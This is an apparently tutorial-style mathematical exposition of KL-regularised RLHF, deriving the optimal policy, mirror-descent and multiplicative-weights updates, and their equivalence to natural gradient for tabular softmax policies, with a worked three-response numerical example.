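# Natural gradient, Fisher geometry and mirror descent in KL-regularised RLHF

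## The KL-regularised objective and its optimal policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. People compare the model's responses, a second model learns from their choices to score responses, and an optimisation algorithm changes the language model's weights so that its responses score higher. The usual objective also penalises drift from the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the models' weights only through the probability distributions they produce.

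Natural gradient methods and mirror descent measure their steps in a similar way. Natural gradient methods rescale the gradient using the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the distribution. Mirror descent maximises a linear approximation of the objective, minus a divergence from the current point. For a softmax policy with a separate score for every response, the two methods make the same update, and several algorithms used for language models approximate it. In KL-regularised RLHF, the policy that these updates should reach can be derived exactly.

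### Prompts, responses and the policy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave the problem its current form in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. A prompt x comes from a fixed distribution, the model writes a response y, and a reward function r(x, y) assigns one number to the complete response. They trained a network on human choices among four continuations of the same text and used it as r. In mathematics or programming, the number can come from a program that checks the answer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the objective stays the same in that case.

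Because the reward is given for the whole response, theorists often treat the response as one action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, which is a decision problem with a context (the prompt), one choice (the response) and one payoff. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting.

The policy π is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. A language model builds that distribution token by token:

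π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · … · π(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

The probability of a response is exactly the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the earlier tokens, so the log-probability of the response is the sum of the token log-probabilities. A softmax gives each token probability. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026), the network turns the prompt and the earlier tokens into a feature vector, which is multiplied by a matrix to give one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials.

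Derivations are easier for a tabular softmax policy, in which every response (or every choice of token after every prefix) has a free logit of its own. With one logit θ_y per response,

π(y|x) = exp(θ_y) / Σ_z exp(θ_z)

No working language model is tabular, because the same weights determine the probabilities of all its responses. Results for the tabular case are exact there, but extending them to other cases requires a separate argument.

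### The objective

Let π_ref be the reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. RLHF maximises

J_β(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Here E_π averages over prompts and over the responses that π writes, and β > 0 is the weight on the KL penalty (Huang and colleagues write it as 1/η). The order of the arguments in KL(π‖π_ref) matters. If π never gives a response that π_ref often gives, KL(π‖π_ref) can still be finite, but KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite. The penalty in J_β is therefore mild when π drops responses that are common under π_ref, and severe when π gives high probability to responses that are nearly impossible under π_ref.

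Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty because it works like an entropy bonus, keeps the policy in the range where the learned reward is still valid, and, in their style tasks, had to keep the text coherent, since the labellers judged only style. Textbooks, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most often justify the penalty by reward-model error. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds the fair caution that a smaller region around π_ref limits the damage a flawed reward can do, but the optimiser still maximises that reward inside the region. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward, because without it the optimal policy puts all probability on the highest-scoring response and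 no longer functions well as a language model.

Because the KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, we can include it in the reward. Maximising J_β is the same as maximising the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. Implementations usually compute the logarithm by summing the differences between the policy's and the reference policy's token log-probabilities. Unlike an ordinary reward, this adjusted reward depends on the policy.

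### The policy gradient

The score of a response is ∇ log π(y|x), the direction in weight space that raises its log-probability fastest. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the policy gradient from it in a few lines. Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, the gradient of the expected reward is

∇E_π[r] = E_π[r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)]

Probabilities sum to one, so the score ∇ log π averages to zero under π, and subtracting from r any number that does not depend on y leaves the gradient unchanged. A natural choice is the average reward for the prompt, which gives the advantage A(x, y) = r(x, y) − E_π[r] and the gradient E_π[A ∇ log π]. An ordinary gradient step adds α times this vector to the weights. REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient algorithm, estimates this expectation from sampled responses.

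The same formula holds for J_β with the adjusted reward in place of r, because differentiating the log π inside the adjusted reward adds only a multiple of the average score, which is zero.

Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, with π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), rewards (0, 0.5, 1) and β = 0.5. The reference policy gives the worst response most often and has an average reward of 0.25, so the advantages at π_ref are −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. For a tabular softmax policy, the gradient with respect to each logit is the response's probability times its advantage, which gives −0.15, 0.075 and 0.075. The third response has three times the advantage of the second, but their logits have the same gradient because the policy gives the third response only a third as often. The KL penalty doesn't affect this first gradient, because log(π/π_ref) is zero when the two policies are equal.

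### The optimal policy

The maximiser of J_β over all distributions has a closed form, which Ziegler and colleagues already used:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove it by rewriting the objective as a KL divergence. Take logarithms in the definition of π* and solve for the reward:

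r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Put this into J_β for a single prompt. The terms in log π_ref cancel, and

J_β(π) = E_π[β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z − β log(π/π_ref)] = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments coincide, so π* is the unique maximiser and J_β(π*) = β log Z. Subtracting one value from the other gives the value-gap identity:

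J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

With many prompts, both sides are averages over prompts. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same π* with a Lagrange multiplier λ. It sets the derivative r − β(log(π/π_ref) + 1) + λ to zero for every response, chooses λ so that the probabilities sum to one, and deduces uniqueness from the objective's strict concavity in the probabilities. The derivation through the KL divergence has the advantage of also covering every suboptimal policy.

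The identity is exact whenever β > 0, Z is finite and π_ref gives positive probability to every response that π can produce. It needs no small-step approximation and no assumption about the network. One policy has a higher J_β than another exactly when its KL(π‖π*) is lower, so maximising J_β is the same as minimising that divergence. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference: π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, π* is the posterior, and the aim of training is to find the distribution closest to the posterior among those the network can represent. They also note that the network may be unable to represent π*. In that case even perfect training leaves a gap between π and π*, which the identity still measures.

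In the example, the exponential factors are 1, e and e²:

| Response | π_ref | Reward | exp(r/β) | π_ref · exp(r/β) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.379 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.343 |

The fifth column sums to Z ≈ 2.154. Expected reward rises from 0.25 under π_ref to about 0.532 under π*, and the divergence KL(π*‖π_ref) is about 0.297. The objective is therefore J_β(π*) ≈ 0.532 − 0.5 · 0.297 ≈ 0.384, which is also 0.5 · log 2.154. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so J_β(π_ref) = 0.25. The gap of 0.134 is β times KL(π_ref‖π*) ≈ 0.268, consistent with the identity. A policy that always gives the third response gets the full reward of 1, but its penalty is 0.5 · log 10 ≈ 1.151, so its objective is about −0.151, lower than the reference policy's.

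The optimal policy does not necessarily make the best response the most frequent one. For a fixed π_ref, π* depends only on r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves π* unchanged, because the constant cancels against Z, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. At β = 2, π* is (0.522, 0.335, 0.143), which is close to the reference; at β = 0.1, it gives the third response 98% of the time. As β goes to zero, π* concentrates on the highest reward among the responses that π_ref can produce, a restriction that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes explicit. A response with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward.

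A policy π is optimal when the adjusted reward r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response. At π* it equals β log Z, which is 0.384 for all three responses in this example. The advantages are therefore all zero, and so is the policy gradient.

### Two KL penalties with different jobs

In each round of training, the current policy π_k generates a batch of responses, and the algorithm uses them to compute π_(k+1). Many algorithms keep π_(k+1) close to π_k, some by adding a further penalty (1/η) KL(π_(k+1)‖π_k), because advantages measured on one policy's responses are unreliable for a policy that generates very different ones. This penalty differs from the one in J_β, though the two are easy to confuse in the literature.

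The penalty to π_ref affects which policy is optimal, so changing π_ref or β changes π*. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence from the initial model near a target, so π* changed during those runs too. The penalty to the current policy limits the size of each step. Its value and gradient are both zero when the policy stops changing, so it does not affect where exact updates converge. *OR Else* (2026), which modifies PPO (proximal policy optimisation), describes the same two roles. Its frozen reference keeps the model near its starting point, while its importance ratio divides a sampled token's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that generated the batch.

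In practice, the same symbol and the same line of code can serve either purpose. GRPO, a relative of PPO, scores each response against others to the same prompt. According to *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), its KL term originally measured divergence from a reference such as the supervised model, but iterative variants can use the current policy instead. The paper's own GRPO baseline trains from scratch with no reference model, so it penalises divergence from the policy that generated the batch, with a weight of 0.04 that is also called β. This penalty helped, since error on tasks with sparse rewards grew during training without it, but it did not define a π* of the kind derived above.

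Suppose an algorithm solves the regularised problem exactly, replaces π_ref with the solution and repeats. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that after k rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(k r/β), where π_ref is the original reference. This is the optimum for a penalty of weight β/k. In the example, two rounds give (0.072, 0.268, 0.660), and further rounds move the policy towards choosing only the third response. A KL penalty to a moving reference therefore slows the policy's movement but does not determine its limit.

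Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning tasks turn off the KL penalty to π_ref. The objective is then expected reward alone, and any distribution over the highest-reward responses is optimal. π_ref matters only as the starting point for training. Training can still limit the size of each step.

### Why the formula does not hand over the model

π* is hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, a continuation had 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes more than 10^112 terms. Z can instead be estimated by averaging exp(r/β) over responses sampled from π_ref, as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does, but the estimate can be badly wrong when high-reward responses are rare. Suppose one response in a million earns reward 1, the rest earn 0,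 and β = 0.05. The true Z is about 486, nearly all of it from the rare successes, but a thousand samples will almost certainly miss them and give an estimate of 1. Even an exact Z(x) would not be enough to sample from π* token by token, because each next-token probability needs a similar average over all the ways the response could continue. Ziegler and colleagues approximated the reward of the optimal policy by drawing many continuations from the initial model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, their trained policies still fell well short of that optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. At large divergences the comparison became impractical. A training algorithm can do without Z, because the policy gradient needs only differences between rewards and log-probability ratios on responses sampled from the current policy. It then has to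 approach π* in steps. The strict concavity that made π* unique is of limited help here, because it holds in the probabilities, whereas the expected reward of a softmax policy, as Huang and colleagues stress, is not concave in the logits.

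## Deriving the exact update by mirror descent

Mirror descent updates the probabilities π(y) directly. The expected reward Σ_y π(y) r(y) is linear in these probabilities, and each step produces a new distribution over all responses. Getting a network with shared weights to reproduce that distribution is a separate problem. The formulas below omit the prompt x because the same step applies to each prompt separately.

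### Gradient ascent as a penalised linear problem

Gradient ascent on a function f adds α∇f(θ_k) to the current point θ_k. The same step is the solution of a small optimisation problem:

θ_(k+1) = argmax_θ { f(θ_k) + ⟨∇f(θ_k), θ − θ_k⟩ − (1/2α) ‖θ − θ_k‖² }

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of a and b. The first two terms are the linear approximation of f around θ_k. A linear function has no maximum, so the squared distance is needed to keep the solution near θ_k. Setting the derivative to zero gives ∇f(θ_k) = (θ − θ_k)/α, which rearranges to the usual gradient ascent step, θ = θ_k + α∇f(θ_k).

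Squared distance is a poor measure of change in probabilities. In the three-response example, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the probabilities is the reward vector (0, 0.5, 1). Starting from π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a step with α = 0.5 gives (0.6, 0.55, 0.6). This sums to 1.75, so we replace it with the nearest distribution, (0.35, 0.30, 0.35). The second response has twice the policy's average reward, but its probability stays at 0.30 because this update changes each probability in proportion to its reward minus the unweighted mean of the three rewards, which is 0.5. With α = 2 the nearest distribution is (0, 0.1, 0.9), so the policy can no longer produce the response that was most likely under π_ref. Squared distance does not prevent this, because it counts a change from 0.01 to zero as no larger than a change from 0.50 to 0.51.

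### Bregman divergences and the mirror map

Mirror descent replaces half the squared distance with a Bregman divergence. Take a differentiable convex function h and define

D_h(p, q) = h(p) − h(q) − ⟨∇h(q), p − q⟩

This is the height of h at p above its tangent plane at q. Convexity guarantees that it is never negative, but in general D_h(p, q) and D_h(q, p) differ. Choosing h(p) = ½‖p‖² gives back ½‖p − q‖², so gradient ascent is one case of mirror descent. The general step is

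π_(k+1) = argmax_p { ⟨g_k, p⟩ − (1/η) D_h(p, π_k) }

where p ranges over all distributions and g_k is the gradient of the objective with respect to the probabilities at π_k.

The gradient ∇h is known as the mirror map. Its role is visible in the optimality condition, which *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent* (2022) states for a general h. If every response keeps a positive probability, the condition reduces to

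∇h(π_(k+1)) = ∇h(π_k) + η g_k + c

with the same constant c for every response, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The step is therefore an ordinary addition, but in the coordinates ∇h(π). Inverting the mirror map turns the result back into probabilities.

For distributions, the standard choice is negative entropy, h(p) = Σ p log p, whose mirror map is log p + 1. Lan (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, works out the divergence:

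D_h(p, q) = Σ p log p − Σ q log q − Σ (1 + log q)(p − q) = Σ p log(p/q) − Σ (p − q)

Both distributions sum to one, so the last sum is zero and D_h(p, q) = KL(p‖q). In the mirror-descent step, the new policy p is the first argument and the current policy π_k is the second, so the penalty is KL(p‖π_k).

### The multiplicative-weights update

Without a penalty to π_ref, the gradient g_k is simply r. The mirror condition becomes log π_(k+1) = log π_k + ηr + constant, and exponentiating gives

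π_(k+1)(y) = π_k(y) exp(η r(y)) / Z_k, with Z_k = Σ_z π_k(z) exp(η r(z))

This is the multiplicative-weights update. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states it in this form for language models, with a prompt as the state and a complete response as the action. The update solves the KL-regularised objective of the previous section with π_k in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β, so the earlier proof of the optimum applies unchanged. The linear approximation introduces no error here because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. Using advantages instead of rewards gives the same update.

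In the example, η = 0.5 gives the factors 1, 1.284 and 1.649. Dividing by Z_0 ≈ 1.150 gives (0.522, 0.335, 0.143), so the second response now gains probability. A response gains probability when its reward exceeds (1/η) log Z_k, which is 0.280 here, slightly above the average reward of 0.25. This threshold is close to the average for small η and rises towards the highest reward as η grows, so a response with a reward just above average can lose probability in a large step. No finite step reduces a positive probability to zero.

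The update has more than one origin. Nemirovski and Yudin introduced mirror descent for general convex optimisation. It is usually dated to their 1983 book, though Šiška (2025), in *Policy gradient methods for RL in general spaces*, traces it to a 1979 paper by Nemirovski. He credits the modern form, a linear term minus a divergence, to Beck and Teboulle in 2003. Freund and Schapire reached the multiplicative rule through a betting problem. In their Hedge algorithm, from the 1990s, a gambler divides a stake among several strategies and, after each round, multiplies each strategy's weight by a factor that falls exponentially with its loss. The losses in Hedge may change arbitrarily from round to round, but the reward function in RLHF usually stays fixed, which makes the combined effect of many steps simple.

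### Early stopping and the KL penalty

Repeating the unpenalised step is the procedure described earlier in which each solution becomes the next reference policy, here with penalty weight 1/η. After t steps,

π_t(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(tη r(y))

The KL-regularised optimum is π* ∝ π_ref exp(r/β). If training starts from the reference policy, so that π_0 = π_ref, the policy after t steps is exactly the optimum for β = 1/(ηt). Stopped runs and penalised optima all lie on the curve π_ref exp(s·r)/Z, with s = ηt for a run stopped after t steps and s = 1/β for a penalised optimum. The final policy depends only on the sum of the step sizes, so twenty steps with η = 0.1 and two steps with η = 1 end at the same policy.

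In the example with η = 0.5, four unpenalised steps give s = 2 and reach (0.279, 0.379, 0.343), the optimum for β = 0.5, and a fifth step goes past it. Each policy on this curve has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same KL(π‖π_ref), since a policy with equal divergence and more reward would have a higher J_β than the optimum. An exact run without a penalty therefore gets as much reward at a given KL from the reference as a penalised run does.

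The equivalence is exact only if π_0 equals π_ref, the reward model stays fixed, and every prompt receives the same number of steps. If π_0 differs from π_ref, the ratio π_0/π_ref stays in the formula however long training lasts. If the developers retrain the reward model partway through, the exponent contains the sum of the successive rewards, and the result is the optimum for their average. In a tabular model, where prompts share no parameters, a prompt that appears in twice as many batches as another ends up with half the effective β.

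Above all, the updates must be multiplicative. Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits leaves the curve at the first step. Its gradient at π_ref is (−0.15, 0.075, 0.075), so it raises the second and third logits equally. On the curve, the third logit must rise by s/2 more than the second, because its reward is higher by 0.5. Early stopping can therefore replace a KL penalty only to the extent that the algorithm approximates the exact step.

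### Two ways to include the reference penalty

When the objective is J_β, the penalty βKL(p‖π_ref) can enter the step in two forms. The simpler one linearises it together with the reward. The gradient of J_β with respect to the probabilities at π_k is r − β log(π_k/π_ref) − β. Apart from the constant, which cancels, this is the adjusted reward of the previous section. Multiplying π_k by the exponential of η times the adjusted reward gives the linearised update:

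π_(k+1) ∝ π_k exp(η[r − β log(π_k/π_ref)]) = π_k^(1−ηβ) · π_ref^(ηβ) · exp(ηr)

The alternative approximates only the reward and keeps the penalty exact in the subproblem:

π_(k+1) = argmax_p { ⟨r, p⟩ − β KL(p‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(p‖π_k) }

At the maximum, r − β log(p/π_ref) − (1/η) log(p/π_k) has the same value for every response. Multiplying by η and collecting the terms in log p gives

(1 + ηβ) log p = log π_k + ηβ log π_ref + ηr + constant

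and hence the exact-penalty update:

π_(k+1) ∝ [π_k · π_ref^(ηβ) · exp(ηr)]^(1/(1+ηβ))

Lan uses this second form for regularised problems in general, and notes that the solution keeps its exponential form when the regulariser is a KL divergence to a fixed policy. With most other regularisers, the subproblem has no closed-form solution.

Because π* is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), the product π_ref^(ηβ) exp(ηr) is proportional to π*^(ηβ). Substituting this into both results shows what they have in common:

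- Linearised: π_(k+1) ∝ π_k^(1−ηβ) · π*^(ηβ)
- Exact penalty: π_(k+1) ∝ π_k^(1/(1+ηβ)) · π*^(ηβ/(1+ηβ))

Both updates combine the current policy with the optimum by adding their log-probabilities with weights that sum to one. Among policies that give every response a positive probability, π* is the only fixed point of either update, because at a fixed point log π_k − log π* must be the same for every response, which makes the two policies equal. An exact-penalty step of size η is identical to a linearised step of size η/(1+ηβ), so the two forms differ only in step size when whole responses are the actions.

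The difference matters when steps are large. In the linearised update, the weight on log π_k is 1 − ηβ. When ηβ = 1, this weight is zero, and the policy reaches π* in one step from any starting policy that gives every response positive probability. When ηβ is between 1 and 2, the steps overshoot, and when it is above 2, the log-ratios between π_k and π* grow at every step. In the exact-penalty update, the corresponding weight is between 0 and 1 for every positive η, so the policy never overshoots, but it reaches π* in one step only in the limit η → ∞.

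A short identity explains why ηβ = 1 is special. With g_k the gradient above,

J_β(p) = J_β(π_k) + ⟨g_k, p − π_k⟩ − β KL(p‖π_k)

The error from linearising J_β at the current policy π_k is β times the KL divergence to π_k. This follows from the definition of KL divergence, and Šiška bases his derivation of mirror descent on the equivalent result for sequences of actions. When 1/η = β, the mirror-descent subproblem is J_β itself, so solving it gives π*. When 1/η > β, the subproblem is a lower bound on J_β that equals J_β at π_k, so maximising it cannot reduce J_β. Šiška assumes 1/η ≥ β to prove that an exact step never lowers the objective.

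### Several steps of the example

With β = 0.5 and η = 0.5, ηβ is 0.25, so the weight on log π_k is 0.75 in the linearised update and 0.8 in the exact-penalty update. Starting from π_ref, the first linearised step gives the same policy as the unpenalised step, (0.522, 0.335, 0.143), because the penalty's gradient is zero at π_ref. The table shows how the linearised policy changes and gives KL(π_k‖π*) for all three updates, where π* is the optimum for β = 0.5 in every case.

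| Steps k | Linearised policy π_k | KL(π_k‖π*), linearised | KL(π_k‖π*), exact penalty | KL(π_k‖π*), no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| 1 | (0.522, 0.335, 0.143) | 0.161 | 0.181 | 0.161 |
| 2 | (0.460, 0.356, 0.184) | 0.094 | 0.120 | 0.075 |
| 3 | (0.413, 0.368, 0.219) | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.019 |
| 4 | (0.378, 0.375, 0.247) | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.000 |
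| 8 | (0.309, 0.380, 0.311) | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.241 |

The shortfall of J_β from its maximum equals β times the divergence, by the value-gap identity. After four linearised steps, J_β has risen from 0.25 to 0.368, which leaves it about 0.015 below its maximum of 0.384.

The unpenalised run reaches π* first and then moves past it. After eight steps it is almost as far from π* as it was at the start, though its expected reward is still rising. All three runs start from π_ref, so they stay on the same curve π_ref exp(s·r)/Z. Without a penalty, s grows by 0.5 at every step. In the linearised run, s equals (1 − 0.75^k)/β after k steps, so it approaches 1/β = 2 without passing it. For a run that starts at π_ref, the penalty changes only how far the policy travels along the curve.

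If the starting policy π_0 is any other policy with full support, its exponent after k linearised steps is (1 − ηβ)^k. For ηβ between 0 and 2 this tends to 0, so the penalty removes the starting policy's influence in the limit. In the unpenalised update the exponent is always 1.

### Policy mirror descent for sequences of tokens

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a sequence of choices in which each action affects the next state. For a language model, the state can be the prompt with the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The counterpart of the reward is the action value Q_k(s, a), the expected reward after choosing token a in state s and letting π_k write the rest, minus any KL penalties on those later tokens. Policy mirror descent applies the updates above in every state, with Q_k in place of r. Without a penalty to the reference, this gives

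π_(k+1)(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(η Q_k(s, a))

The linear approximation is no longer exact, because a response's probability is a product of token probabilities and the value of one token depends on the policy for later tokens. The performance difference lemma writes the gap in value between two policies as an average over the states that the new policy visits. Those states are unknown before the update, so mirror descent averages over the states that the old policy visits instead, which is where the approximation enters Šiška's derivation.

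Because of this, the one-step result no longer holds. A linearised step with ηβ = 1 gives π_(k+1) ∝ π_ref exp(Q_k/β), which is the optimal next-token policy only if π_k generates the rest of the response. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) studies this rule under the name soft policy iteration, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. For responses of at most T tokens, the first step makes the choice of the last token optimal, since nothing follows it. The second step does the same for the token before it, and so on back to the first token. Reaching π* exactly can therefore take T steps, even if every Q_k is exact.

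The general theory has several sources. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) applied mirror descent to average reward minus a Bregman divergence with weight 1/η. In *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021) credit that 2017 paper with first interpreting the natural policy gradient as mirror descent. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) started from dynamic programming and developed a theory of regularised MDPs in which a general convex function of the policy can replace entropy or KL divergence. Their regularised policy iteration is the limit of the exact-penalty update as η goes to infinity.

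Lan gave policy mirror descent its own convergence proofs. The value of a policy is not concave in the token probabilities, so the standard analysis of mirror descent does not apply. He replaced concavity with a weaker property that follows from the performance difference lemma, and allowed for estimated action values and approximate solutions to the subproblems. He assumed a uniform starting policy throughout, which bounds KL(π‖π_0) by the logarithm of the number of actions. This bound fails in RLHF because the starting policy is far from uniform. In the three-response example, the bound would be log 3 ≈ 1.10, but a policy that always gives the third response has a divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.30 from π_ref.

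Xiao's 2022 work on policy gradient methods concentrated on problems without a regulariser and showed that step sizes growing geometrically make convergence much faster. Zhan and colleagues kept the regulariser and let it determine the divergence. Lan's general framework does not specify how the two should be related, whereas in their algorithm the regulariser h generates the Bregman divergence for the step. The algorithm then needs only a running vector ξ in each state:

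ξ_(k+1) = ξ_k/(1+ηβ) + η Q_k/(1+ηβ)

If h is KL(p‖π_ref), its Bregman divergence is the ordinary KL divergence, because the terms that contain π_ref are linear in p and drop out. The vector ξ_k is then log(π_k/π_ref) up to a constant, and the recursion is the exact-penalty update written in logarithms. The construction helps instead with regularisers that are not smooth or not strongly convex, such as a hard limit on certain actions.

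Recent work on language models mostly returns to whole responses, where Q_k is just r and each subproblem has the closed form derived above. Huang and colleagues' Approximate Policy Mirror Descent solves a series of these subproblems approximately with gradient steps. According to Xu and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 trained the models with an approximate update that replaces log Z_k, which is hard to estimate from a few sampled responses, with η times the mean reward.

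## Deriving the same update as a natural gradient

Mirror descent computes a new distribution over responses without specifying which parameters produce it. A natural gradient method instead updates the parameters θ, which then determine the new distribution. For a tabular softmax policy, both methods give the same distribution at every step size.

### The Fisher matrix

Suppose we add a small vector d to the parameters. A Taylor expansion of log π gives the resulting change in the policy as a KL divergence:

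KL(π_θ‖π_(θ+d)) = −⟨E_π[∇ log π], d⟩ − ½ dᵀ E_π[∇² log π] d + terms of third order

The first term is zero because the score ∇ log π averages to zero under π. Differentiating that zero average once more shows that E_π[∇² log π] = −E_π[∇ log π (∇ log π)ᵀ], so

KL(π_θ‖π_(θ+d)) ≈ ½ dᵀFd, with F = E_π[∇ log π (∇ log π)ᵀ]

F is the Fisher matrix, the covariance of the score. It contains no rewards and measures only how far a parameter change moves the distribution. With many prompts, F is the average of the per-prompt Fisher matrices.

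Swapping the arguments of the divergence leaves the second-order term unchanged, so both orders give the same F. In the three-response example, adding 0.5 times the rewards to the logits of π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives π_1 = (0.522, 0.335, 0.143). For this change d in the logits, the quadratic form ½ dᵀFd is 0.0141, while KL(π_ref‖π_1) is 0.0148 and KL(π_1‖π_ref) is 0.0156, which are 5% and 11% higher. For a step a tenth as long, the excess falls to about 0.6% and 1.1%.

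### Steepest ascent per unit of KL

The natural gradient step replaces the squared distance that limits an ordinary gradient step with the quadratic approximation of the KL divergence:

d = argmax_d { ⟨∇J, d⟩ − (1/2η) dᵀFd }

Setting the derivative to zero gives Fd = η∇J, so d = ηF⁻¹∇J if F is invertible. The vector F⁻¹∇J is the natural gradient. Among all small changes with the same ½ dᵀFd, a change in this direction raises J the most.

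Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, argued that the ordinary gradient is not the steepest direction when the parameter space has an underlying structure, and derived the natural gradient for perceptrons and for separating mixed signals. Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, extended the idea to reinforcement learning, averaging the Fisher matrix F over the states that the policy visits. He pointed out that the ordinary gradient is the steepest direction only if F is replaced by the identity matrix. This assumes that a unit change in any parameter alters the policy equally, which is false for logits.

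Kakade also thought it unfortunate that F does not converge to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective, since a method that used the Hessian would be faster near a maximum. He was maximising average reward with no penalty. With a KL penalty on whole responses the complaint no longer applies. If parameters θ* produce the KL-regularised optimum π*, the value-gap identity gives

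J_β(θ* + d) = J_β(θ*) − β KL(π_(θ*+d)‖π*) ≈ J_β(θ*) − (β/2) dᵀFd

The Hessian at the optimum is therefore −βF, so a natural gradient step with η = 1/β is a Newton step near the optimum. This holds for any smooth parameterisation that can represent π*.

### The calculation for a tabular softmax policy

With one logit per response, log π(y) = θ_y − log Σ_z exp(θ_z). Its gradient is e_y − π, where e_y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere, and π is the vector of probabilities. Averaging the outer product of this vector with itself gives

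F = diag(π) − ππᵀ

The diagonal entries of F are π_i(1 − π_i) and the others are −π_iπ_j. *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence* (2022) computes the derivatives ∂π_i/∂θ_j entry by entry and obtains the same matrix. At π_ref in the example, the rows of F are (0.24, −0.18, −0.06), (−0.18, 0.21, −0.03) and (−0.06, −0.03, 0.09).

Multiplying a vector v by F subtracts its average under π from each entry and then scales the entry by the response's probability:

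(Fv)_i = π_i (v_i − E_π[v])

Because F is also the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities, the chain rule turns the gradient with respect to the probabilities into the gradient with respect to the logits. The former is r − β log(π/π_ref) − β, as in the derivation of the linearised mirror-descent step. F sends the constant −β to zero, which leaves

∇_θ J_β = Fu, with u = r − β log(π/π_ref)

So the policy gradient with respect to the logits is the Fisher matrix F times the adjusted reward u. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022), which uses an entropy bonus of weight τ instead of the KL penalty, labels r − τ log π − τ as the gradient with respect to the logits. That expression is actually the gradient with respect to the probabilities, and must be multiplied by F to give the gradient with respect to the logits.

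To recover u from Fu we would like to invert F, but F has no inverse, since it sends every constant vector to zero. Nothing else is lost: vᵀFv is the variance of v under π, and if every response has positive probability, this is zero only when v is constant. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse F† handles the gap by returning the shortest vector that F maps to the given one. Applied to the gradient, it gives

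F†∇_θ J_β = F†Fu = u − ū

where ū is the plain, unweighted mean of the entries of u. The natural gradient step is θ_(k+1) = θ_k + η(u_k − ū_k), and since a softmax ignores a constant added to all its logits,

π_(k+1) ∝ π_k exp(η[r − β log(π_k/π_ref)])

This is the linearised mirror-descent update, and for β = 0 it is multiplicative weights. The derivation uses no approximation after defining the step, so the identity is exact for every η, provided the policy is tabular and the gradient is exact.

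In the second step of the example, with η = β = 0.5, the adjusted reward at π_1 is (0.070, 0.445, 0.820). The penalty has reduced the difference between the third and first responses from 1 to 0.75. Adding half of the adjusted reward to the logits gives the policy (0.460, 0.356, 0.184), which is the second policy in the linearised mirror-descent run.

### What the Fisher matrix corrects

At π_ref, where the penalty has no effect on the gradient, the two directions are:

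| Response | π_ref | Advantage A | Ordinary gradient, π_ref · A | Pseudo-inverse result, F†∇J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.25 | −0.150 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.5 |

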